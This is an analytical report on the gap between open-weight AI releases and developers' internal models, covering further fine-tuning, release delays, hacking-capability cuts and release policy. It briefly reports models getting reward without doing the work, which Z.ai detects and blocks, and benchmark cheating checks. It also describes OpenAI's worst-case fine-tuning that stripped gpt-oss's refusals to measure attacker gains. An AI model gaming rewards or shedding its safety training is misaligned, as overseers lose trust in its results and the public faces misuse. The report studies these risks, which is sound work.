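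Some details still call for caution. Z.ai said the original checks for cheating on two benchmarks rejected valid work, so it used a language model to look for cheating instead. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3's lead over Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (84.5% against 83.8%) is within the margin of error for a single run of 1,507 tasks, though its seven-point gain over GLM-5.2 is well outside that margin.

GLM-5.3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai Code Bench while using fewer output tokens. At maximum effort, it used about 75,000 per task, compared with 96,000 for GLM-5.2. At its lower "high" setting, it used about 50,000 and still scored 31.4%. A tester who had only given GLM-5.2 more time to reason would probably not have found this improvement.

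The gains were also uneven. Two months of further training made GLM-5.3 much better at long tasks, with little sign that it knew more. The odds of success rose about eightfold on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but only by a factor of 1.7 on Z.ai Code Bench and 1.6 on CyberGym. (These factors are rough because each score averages easy and hard tasks.) On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, GLM-5.3 scored 91.7%, while CAISI had measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2. That test has little room for improvement, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also describes the new model's general knowledge as less impressive and its score on another knowledge test as well below those of other top models.

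Z.ai added training tasks on finding software flaws and expected the model to get better at finding them. The model improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks. Since Z.ai did not predict this result of its own training, a rival testing GLM-5.2 in July had little chance of forecasting it.

### What a rival holding GLM-5.2 lacked

Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had nearly the same starting point for further training as Z.ai. Z.ai may have returned to the base model instead of continuing from the finished GLM-5.2, but the downloaded weights contained the results of the same pre-training, which is the most expensive part to repeat. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model that Z.ai developed into GLM-5.2, describes a training corpus that began with 27 trillion tokens.

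To supply the missing practice material for GLM-5.3, Z.ai built training environments that resemble real professional work. Some contain tasks that would take an experienced engineer several days. In one, the model has access to computing clusters, documentation and past experiments, and has to find out why a training system is slow, fix it and show that it runs faster without losing accuracy.

Making thousands of such tasks by hand would take too long, so Z.ai automated much of the process. Software agents collect patterns from real work and turn them into tasks. Another agent attempts each task to confirm it can be solved. Z.ai generates an automatic marker without using the reference solution, then tests the marker on a correct solution, an untouched task and an unfinished one. A marker that accepts only the correct solution can reward the model reliably. Z.ai also checks the model's attempts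 for ways of getting the reward without doing the work, and blocks them.

The GLM-5.2 file contains none of this. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed, so a rival would have had to buy or build its own tasks and would have needed the skill to train on them. Lambert contrasts Z.ai's strength in post-training with Moonshot's in pre-training. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index with roughly a quarter of the parameters. A less experienced team with the same file, tasks and chips might have gained much less.

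GLM-5.3's scores therefore show that GLM-5.2's base model could reach at least that level with further training, and that Z.ai was capable of at least that much. They don't show that another organisation could have reached the same level by August. The work may also have taken longer than two months, since Z.ai could have started preparing tasks, or even training, before it released GLM-5.2.

### American training on a Chinese base

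Cursor has shown that a company with good training tasks can greatly improve a model it did not develop. Its March 2026 coding model, Composer 2, started from Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Cursor first trained the model on more code to improve its knowledge, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close copy of the software Cursor's customers use.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
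|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual by Cursor's measurement of K2.5, but only 0.7 points higher by Moonshot's. Most of the 8.6-point gain could come from an agent set-up that suited Composer 2 better than K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is at least 11 points with either baseline.

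The 25-point gain on CursorBench is the largest and the hardest to generalise from. Cursor built this private test from its own engineers' coding sessions. The requests are short and often vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the two versions of SWE-bench that Cursor examined. Composer 2 had been trained on similar work with the same tools, while Kimi K2.5 had no previous training with Cursor's tools. Composer 2 was better than Kimi K2.5 at the work Cursor's customers do, and it narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) on this test. But a rival can't assume that an equal effort would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 25 points on every test.

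Cursor then trained the same Kimi K2.5 weights much further. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. This time there is outside support. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. Kimi K2.5's programming score at release was therefore far below what the same weights could reach with further training.

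Cursor's results reveal less about Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes Cursor employee Lee Robinson as saying that the Kimi base supplied roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training. Cursor says 85% of the computing power for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning, which leaves about 15% for Moonshot's contribution.

Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models (Faisal 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). If it applies the same training to an American base model, the difference in results will give some idea of how much the Kimi weights contributed, as opposed to Cursor's training.

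### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the gains were much smaller in one field than in the other. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools to estimate what an attacker could achieve with the model. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

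The modified model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and it led by one point on that test. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than an updated DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

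Further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the hacking tests, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these skills.

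OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3), so the comparison favoured gpt-oss. When one of these models still matched gpt-oss, as Kimi K2 did on one biology test, it is safer to conclude that releasing gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. But the comparison does not show that further training could raise gpt-oss higher than the models it beat.

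OpenAI was also evaluating its own model. It invited outside reviewers, including METR (2025), which examined the method but did not attempt an overall assessment of the model or the decision to release it.

OpenAI's training hardly changed gpt-oss's hacking results, but a year later Z.ai's training more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. The difference is most likely due to model size and the supply of training tasks. GLM-5.2 has about six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI trained on a few hundred competition puzzles, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and Wallace and colleagues list this small training set among the study's main limitations. OpenAI's result was a reasonable estimate of what one well-funded attacker could do in 2025, but a less reliable estimate of E, which includes what a state could do with far more tasks and several years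 to work on the same weights.

### Adding an ability or making it more reliable

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without teaching it to solve anything new. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. Training could raise that to nine out of ten by making the successful approach more common. If reinforcement learning did only this, a rival could estimate a model's ceiling with little compute, by letting it try each problem many times and counting the problems it solved at least once.

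Cursor tested this idea while training Composer 2 by tracking both its average score and its best score from several attempts. Both scores rose. If training had only made existing solutions more reliable, the best-of-several score would have stayed flat. This suggests that Composer 2 learned to solve problems it couldn't previously solve within the number of attempts Cursor allowed. The original model might still have solved some of them with thousands of attempts. Even so, a rival who tests a release with a modest number of attempts can't assume the result is the best the model could do after further training.

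Practice alone can add only so much, because the model has to succeed occasionally before the training can reward it. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a task, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one success. If the chance is one in 10,000, that falls to 0.16%, and the model will usually learn nothing from the task. A trainer can overcome this with easier tasks that lead up to the hard one, or with partial credit, but both need someone who understands the subject well enough to design them.

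Knowledge missing from the training data is harder to supply. Practice can teach a model to use what it knows or to look things up, but is an inefficient way to learn a large body of facts. The usual remedy is more pre-training on suitable texts, which can also make later practice more effective. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

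However, leaving material out of training does not always leave a clear gap in a model's abilities. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pre-training. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed similarly on biology tests to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, so a reduction of that size evidently did not remove much ability. This is little evidence about the effects of more thorough filtering, or about releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which Moonshot cut hacking data.

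### What it costs

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the computers have to store the weights, a correction to each weight, and a running record of past corrections. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, needs about 12 terabytes, or the memory of 150 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Holding its 8-bit version for testing takes about ten of those chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 45 terabytes for training, or 560 chips. Training only a small set of added parameters needs much less memory, but the chips still have to hold and run the full model.

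The practice is also expensive. If each attempt takes 75,000 output tokens, as GLM-5.3's did on Z.ai Code Bench, it would cost 33 cents at Z.ai's price of $4.40 per million. A million attempts would cost about $330,000, not counting the text the model reads or the simulated computers it works on. Cursor spread Composer 2's training over chips in three regions and ran the practice tasks on clusters that could each manage hundreds of thousands of simulated computers.

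A government or a large company can afford to train even the largest open-weight models further. A small testing institute with a few weeks to report usually can't, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI attempted it for GLM-5.2. For organizations with enough money, good training tasks are harder to get than funding. Z.ai says that building and checking its training environments still takes a meaningful amount of human effort, even after automating much of the work.

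## How far a released model trails its developer's best internal system

On the morning of 14 August 2026, the best Z.ai model anyone could download was GLM-5.2. Later that day, the company announced the much stronger GLM-5.3. A rival could have measured GLM-5.2's abilities perfectly that morning and still underestimated Z.ai.

A developer's published weights can fall short of its best internal system because the developer publishes a model late, weakens it before publishing it, publishes a different model from the one it sells, or publishes nothing. Developers have disclosed enough about some of these decisions for outsiders to quantify the gap.

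### Publishing late

The release delay is the time between a developer having a working model and making it public. Developers often release open-weight models in stages. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, only subscribers to its coding plan could use it, according to Lambert. Z.ai said that selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, that wider access would follow, and that it would publish the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. It expected this to take two weeks.

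Z.ai did not make outsiders wait for the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks AI hardware and models, says GLM-5.2's Hugging Face page was created on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced the model. Moonshot, by contrast, has offered its recent models on its paid service first and published the weights about a week and a half later.

| Model | Announced (2026) | Weights public | Wait |
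|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Promised by 27 July | Up to 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Planned for two weeks later | About 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

These waits are only part of the release delay, because each company had a working model before it announced one. Z.ai, for example, must have had GLM-5.3 long enough to test it. The model card describes tests with limits of up to ten hours per task, some with three attempts at each task. The testing could have taken weeks, or only a few days if Z.ai had enough machines to run the tasks side by side.

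The model can also change before the developer releases its weights. If Z.ai's safety work on GLM-5.3 included training it to refuse more requests, the published weights could get a lower hacking score than the model Z.ai described on 14 August. A tester can look for such changes by running the same questions on the paid service before the release and on the downloaded model afterwards.

### Weakening a model before release

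Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking and published a measurement of the effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

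Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removal, testing them on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its defences switched on. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

The version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to Constantin. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth.

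The reduction was large enough to put Moonshot's released model behind DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's count scored 85.7% on the same test. A rival who compared only the two downloadable models would have ranked DeepSeek ahead of Moonshot in hacking, although Moonshot had trained a version that scored higher than either.

The 90.5% score is therefore a better lower bound on the hacking ability of Moonshot's internal AI than the 81% that outsiders can measure. But outsiders can't repeat the test on the unreduced version, because Moonshot hasn't published it. Maier describes that version as a checkpoint, which is a saved stage of training, so it may not have been a finished model Moonshot could sell. The test is also Moonshot's own, so the scores can't be compared with CAISI's or UK AISI's.

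In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it made the cut because it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to this policy, its open models will trail the best closed ones in hacking however good its internal models become. Part of any hacking lag that outsiders measure will then be deliberate, and they can't tell how much unless Moonshot keeps publishing the comparison.

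### Publishing one model and selling another

Alibaba has usually kept its largest Qwen models closed and published smaller ones. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the Max line to January 2025 and describes the release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights in August 2026 as a change of strategy. Until then, outsiders could use Max models only through Alibaba's services. A tester who worked only with downloaded models could not have examined the previous one, Qwen3.7-Max, which, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, had taken the top rank among Chinese models.

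Alibaba soon went back to closed weights when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model whose weights Alibaba had released.

Anyone who studied Qwen3.8-Max in December was therefore studying Alibaba's previous design. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary of the launch on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, reports that both models have about 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of them for each token, compared with 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba also redesigned the attention, the connections between layers and the way the model represents words. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the new model used 24–35% fewer tokens per task, and the cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

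Outsiders will probably see some of this design, because Alibaba says it will publish smaller Qwen4 models. Their files could show how the new attention works, as GLM-5.3-Flash did for Z.ai's next design. They would not show how well it works in a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

A closed model is not always much better than open ones. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that the company published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the rest. Two earlier Qwen models were even closer. Epoch AI gave the closed Qwen3-Max of September 2025 a score of 144.9 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and gave an open-weight Qwen3 model from July 145.8. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3-Max, because Epoch's entry is for a version that answers without long reasoning, while the open model was a reasoning version. Qwen3-Max's score is also uncertain,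 with a range of about 140 to 159. Still, an analyst could not have assumed that Alibaba was hiding something far stronger just because it kept Qwen3-Max closed.

OpenAI left a much larger gap in August 2025. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August and launched the closed GPT-5 family two days later, so it almost certainly already had GPT-5 when it released gpt-oss. The ECI scores the models on the same scale.

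| OpenAI model | Public since | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Closed | 141.6 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Closed | 146.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Open | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 145.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |

On this index, gpt-oss-120b was level with GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. It was 9 points below the full GPT-5, a slightly larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. It scored slightly lower than o3-mini, which OpenAI had released 186 days earlier. OpenAI's best downloadable model was thus about six months behind its public models, and any stronger internal models would make the gap larger.

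gpt-oss-120b looks weaker on the index than in OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini, which covered core reasoning tests. The gap also varies by skill. CAISI measured 85.5% for gpt-oss and 89.8% for GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. gpt-oss trailed by more on hacking tests, scoring 42.2% against GPT-5's 65.6% on CVE-Bench and 49.5% against 73.5% on Cybench.

OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, below the company's own GPT-5 as well as DeepSeek V3.1 (54.8%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (56.2%). Someone who judged OpenAI only by its downloadable models would have ranked it behind the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in software engineering.

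The gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 probably reflects how much computing power OpenAI used to train each model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much, although it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro differed mainly in their security data, so outsiders can link the drop in the hacking score to Moonshot's decision about that data. OpenAI's two models differed in size, training and purpose, so no simple adjustment to gpt-oss's scores would give GPT-5's.

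### Models that never come out

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and described a third, Behemoth, which it was still training. According to Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, about five times as many as Maverick, and Meta had already used it to help train Maverick. Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta never published Behemoth's weights.

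A withheld model is hard to interpret. If Behemoth was as good as Meta's early scores suggested, Meta's best internal system was well ahead of Scout and Maverick, the two models it published. If Meta shelved Behemoth because the finished model disappointed, Scout and Maverick may have been close to the best Meta had. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true, because they had only a few favourable scores from an unfinished model, and neither its weights nor a hosted version to test.

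Meta's next strong model, Muse Spark, was closed from the start, and Meta offered it through a service in April 2026. It scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, the leading open-weight model that spring. An analyst who tracked Meta only through its Llama weights would have missed a model that outscored every open-weight model then available.

Outsiders sometimes know that a system exists but have no score for it. For example, Google DeepMind published results from an "AI co-mathematician" in May 2026, but Epoch AI lists the system as unreleased and leaves its index score blank.

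### How long American developers hold their models

Closed developers have release delays too, and a long one means that an open developer was further behind than the measured lag suggests.

OpenAI, for example, published results for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. When DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 in January 2025, OpenAI had already shown results from o3 but had not released it.

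The delay makes a clear difference to a later comparison. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2025, scored 146.5 on the ECI, just below o3's 147.3. It came out 229 days after customers could use o3 but 346 days after OpenAI published o3's first results. (The two scores are too close to separate, and OpenAI may have kept improving o3 before it went on sale, so the longer figure is approximate.)

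Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a second example. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The two releases were 40 to 69 days apart, depending on the day in April. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before sharing it with anyone. But Fable 5 was a new model, and Anthropic may have spent part of that time building it.

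Mathematical and cryptographic results show that the leading American companies also had unreleased models in the autumn of 2026. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a 5 October paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. The paper refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an internal Claude model had found the results. In early December, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

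These results show that the models could do the work, but outsiders can't use them to estimate the lag in months. None of the models has a public score under the name its developer uses internally. The companies may also have used far more computing power on each problem than a customer could afford, in which case the results came partly from more searching. And the Anthropic model behind the October paper could have been an early version of something the company released in November, or a different model that it still hasn't released.

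Lambert thinks Z.ai probably takes days to release a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He considers it "very, very likely" that the two American companies have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot. He thinks Chinese labs use the time American labs spend on pre-release testing to keep raising their benchmark scores, and that this is probably the main reason the Chinese labs stay so close to the public frontier. He expects Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to be closer to the Chinese pattern.

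Lambert is an informed observer, but he gives no internal dates to support this opinion. The o3 and Mythos cases fit what he writes about American companies. For Z.ai, "days" can only describe the launch of the service, since GLM-5.3's weights were released two weeks later.

### From the public lag to the internal gap

The lag between two releases can be corrected for these delays. Suppose a closed developer has a working model on date A and releases it a days later. An open developer has an equally good model on date B and publishes the weights b days later. The public lag is the time between the two releases:

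public lag = (B + b) − (A + a).

The internal gap is the time between the dates on which the two companies had the models, B − A. Rearranging gives

internal gap = public lag + a − b,

or, in words, the public lag plus the closed developer's release delay minus the open developer's release delay.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's public lag of 64 days runs from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Moonshot's wait before publishing the weights means that b is at least 12. Anthropic's delay is unknown. An assumption of 60 days, which is within the range for Mythos Preview and Fable 5, gives

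64 + 60 − 12 = 112 days.

Comparing the dates gives the same answer. Under this assumption, Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working by 3 July, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro working by 23 October, 112 days later. The gap between the companies would be nearly four months instead of the two that the public lag suggests.

The internal gap grows by a day for each extra day of delay at Anthropic and shrinks by a day for each extra day at Moonshot. The table shows the gap in days for several combinations of the two delays. The last row uses OpenAI's 117-day delay with o3.

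| Anthropic's delay | Moonshot's delay: 12 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 52 | 34 | 4 |
| 30 days | 82 | 64 | 34 |
| 60 days | 112 | 94 | 64 |
| 90 days | 142 | 124 | 94 |
| 117 days | 169 | 151 | 121 |

Only the difference between the two companies' release delays matters, so if the delays were equal, the public lag of 64 days would be correct. The results range from four days to more than five months. The low figures hold only if Moonshot was slower than Anthropic, which is the opposite of Lambert's view of American and Chinese laboratories.

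Anthropic's release history gives a rough upper limit. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. If Anthropic finished Fable 5.1 only after launching Fable 5, its delay was less than 84 days and, given Moonshot's minimum delay of 12 days, the internal gap was less than 136 days. But companies have often made substantial progress on the next model by the time they launch the current one, so Anthropic may have had Fable 5.1's abilities before it launched Fable 5.

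The change in the internal gap between releases can be estimated more reliably than the gap itself. Kimi K3 had a public lag of 95 days, and its weights came out about 11 days after its service launched. Assuming the same 60-day delay before the closed developer's release, its internal gap was about 144 days, compared with 112 for K3.1 Pro. That 32-day improvement would be the same if the assumed delay were 30 or 90 days. It would disappear only if closed developers' delays had grown by about a month between the two comparisons, or if Moonshot's unseen delay before launch had shrunk by about a month.

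The formula also leaves out closed developers who reached the level first but released later or not at all. OpenAI or Google, for example, could have had a model as good as Fable 5.1 before Anthropic did. Moonshot could therefore trail the most advanced American laboratory by longer than it trails Anthropic.

The result also measures when two companies reached the same level, not how far apart their best models were on a given day. Estimating that distance requires a rate of progress. Between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the public closed frontier improved by about 2.3 ECI points a month. If a developer's internal models improve at that rate, they gain about one point during a 12-day delay and about nine during a delay as long as o3's. Nine points is roughly the gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.

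The formula corrects only for delays. It would give a misleading answer for Moonshot's hacking ability, because Moonshot removed security data from the released model. It can't be applied to Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba hasn't published the weights. An analyst can compare the date Qwen4-Max went on sale with the date of an equally good American model, but that compares two closed services.

### Estimating a release delay from outside

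The best evidence of this lag is a dated statement from the developer. OpenAI published results for o3 in December 2024, so the model existed in some form by then, which gives a minimum for the delay before its release. A closed model's system card, the safety report that comes with it, can also help if it dates its tests or describes an earlier version. Epoch AI's data contain entries labelled "pre-release" for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggests that someone outside OpenAI tested both models before the launch on 23 April 2026, but the entries do not give the date of the tests.

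Open-weight developers also leave evidence of when they had a model working. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash was popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, while it was still called Ox Alpha. Z.ai must have had a working version by the day Ox Alpha first appeared there. But outsiders could connect Ox Alpha to Z.ai only after the company confirmed it, and before then they could have credited the model to another company.

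Technical details can show when a developer tested a model more easily than when it built the model. According to GLM-5.3's model card, Z.ai ran many of the model's tests in version 2.1.207 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Z.ai must have run those tests after Anthropic released that version, but the model could have existed earlier. The card also compares GLM-5.3 with a DeepSeek model labelled "0813". If that means 13 August, Z.ai added that model's scores no earlier than the day before the announcement.

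A model's pre-training cannot have ended before its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. Z.ai did not disclose a cutoff for GLM-5.3. Testers can estimate one by asking the model about recent events, but the estimate would mostly date the base model that GLM-5.3 shares with GLM-5.2.

Later releases sometimes reveal how long a developer had been holding a model. If Anthropic released a model and identified it as the one behind the October proof, the delay would be at least the time from 5 October to the release. Without that statement, a rival would have to guess from similar abilities whether it was the same model, and could easily mistake a newer model for the old one.

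Even with good records, the measured delay depends on what counts as "a working model." A checkpoint may reach the final score weeks before the developer finishes training the model to follow instructions safely. Counting from the checkpoint gives a longer delay than counting from the finished model, and companies rarely publish either date. Release dates can also be uncertain. SemiAnalysis dates GLM-5.2 to 16 June and Lambert dates it to 22 June, a six-day difference that is half as long as Moonshot's 12-day wait.

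The known delays are also unrepresentative. Outsiders can date o3 and Mythos Preview because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce them before most people could use them. A company that releases a model a week after finishing it leaves little evidence of the delay, and one that keeps a model private for six months may leave none. The average of the announced delays could therefore be higher or lower than the delay for a model such as Fable 5.1.

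## Why developers release or withhold their weights

Developers weigh the benefits of releasing a model's weights against the drawbacks, and both depend partly on how good the model is. Published models are therefore not a random sample of what developers can build, and the reasons for a release affect what outsiders can infer from it about the models that stayed private.

### What a developer gains

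When many people build on a model, they write software for it, find its faults and work out cheaper ways to run it, and the developer can use the results. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites Meta's count of nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models by 2024. Adoption of a strong free model, whoever trained it, also benefits companies that sell something other than models. It gives Nvidia's customers a reason to buy more chips and Amazon's customers a reason to rent more computers.

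A free model can also take business from a rival's paid one. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. A company far behind the leader has little paid business, so it may lose almost nothing by pushing prices down.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave reasons that had more to do with recruitment and conviction. He argued that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast, that DeepSeek loses little by publishing, and that engineers are proud when others follow their work. He described open source as more a matter of culture than of business. It is hard to tell whether he was sincere, because DeepSeek was then a small company with few paying customers to lose. A developer that kept publishing after its models had become worth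 a lot of money would be better evidence of conviction.

Releasing weights can also help a developer persuade investors. They may doubt a young company's own benchmark scores, but anyone can check a downloadable model. Zhipu, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, can point investors to rankings by outside testers.

### What a developer gives up

Once the weights are public, any hosting company can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Moonshot is trying to recover some of what it spent on training through its licence for Kimi K3, which requires the largest hosts to make a separate agreement. A release also helps competitors. Cursor, for example, built its coding models on Kimi K2.5.

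Misuse of an open model is harder to deal with because the developer can't recall the weights after releasing them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. Reuters notes in its report on the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro that the developer of a widely copied open model has less power to restrict access, watch for abuse or update the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

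They also point out that the industry has no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes a similar one after little testing. This weakens the case for withholding a model, since the company loses the benefits of release and may prevent little misuse.

OpenAI's early history shows how the reasons to withhold weights can grow stronger as models improve. It published the weights of GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version, and kept GPT-3 closed. OpenAI said it feared misuse, such as campaigns to influence public opinion. Björkegren recounts that some observers noted the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful. Fearing misuse and wanting revenue would both lead a company to close its models as they improve, so the sequence alone can't show which mattered more.

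### Meta's changes of policy

Meta became the best-known advocate of open weights partly by accident. When it announced the first LLaMA models in February 2023, it offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them on 3 March. Meta first tried to have the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

A year later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for this policy in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). Much of his argument was commercial. Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. He also expected competition to erode any one model's advantage quickly. He thought Chinese spies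 could probably steal closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mostly hurt other users.

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would stop releasing model weights if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it no longer seemed responsible.

Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. Zuckerberg was more cautious by the end of July, when his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) warned of new safety concerns and said that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. On a call with investors the same day, he also raised the possibility that sharing very large models would mainly help competitors.

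Meta then kept Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026. It still published some open models that year, and in July it joined Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and others in signing a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

Zuckerberg's commercial argument applied to a company that did not sell its models and was trying to weaken companies that did. It is less persuasive for a company with a strong model it could charge for. In mid-2024, Llama was a good guide to the best model Meta was willing to show anyone, but after the change it no longer was.

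### Moonshot's rule on hacking ability

Moonshot stated a narrower policy for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was that open weights should not extend the overall frontier of hacking ability. It defended the release by saying that closed models already available to the public were stronger. Maier reports that Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for example when a team checks old code that rarely gets a security review, and that powerful abilities should spread gradually.

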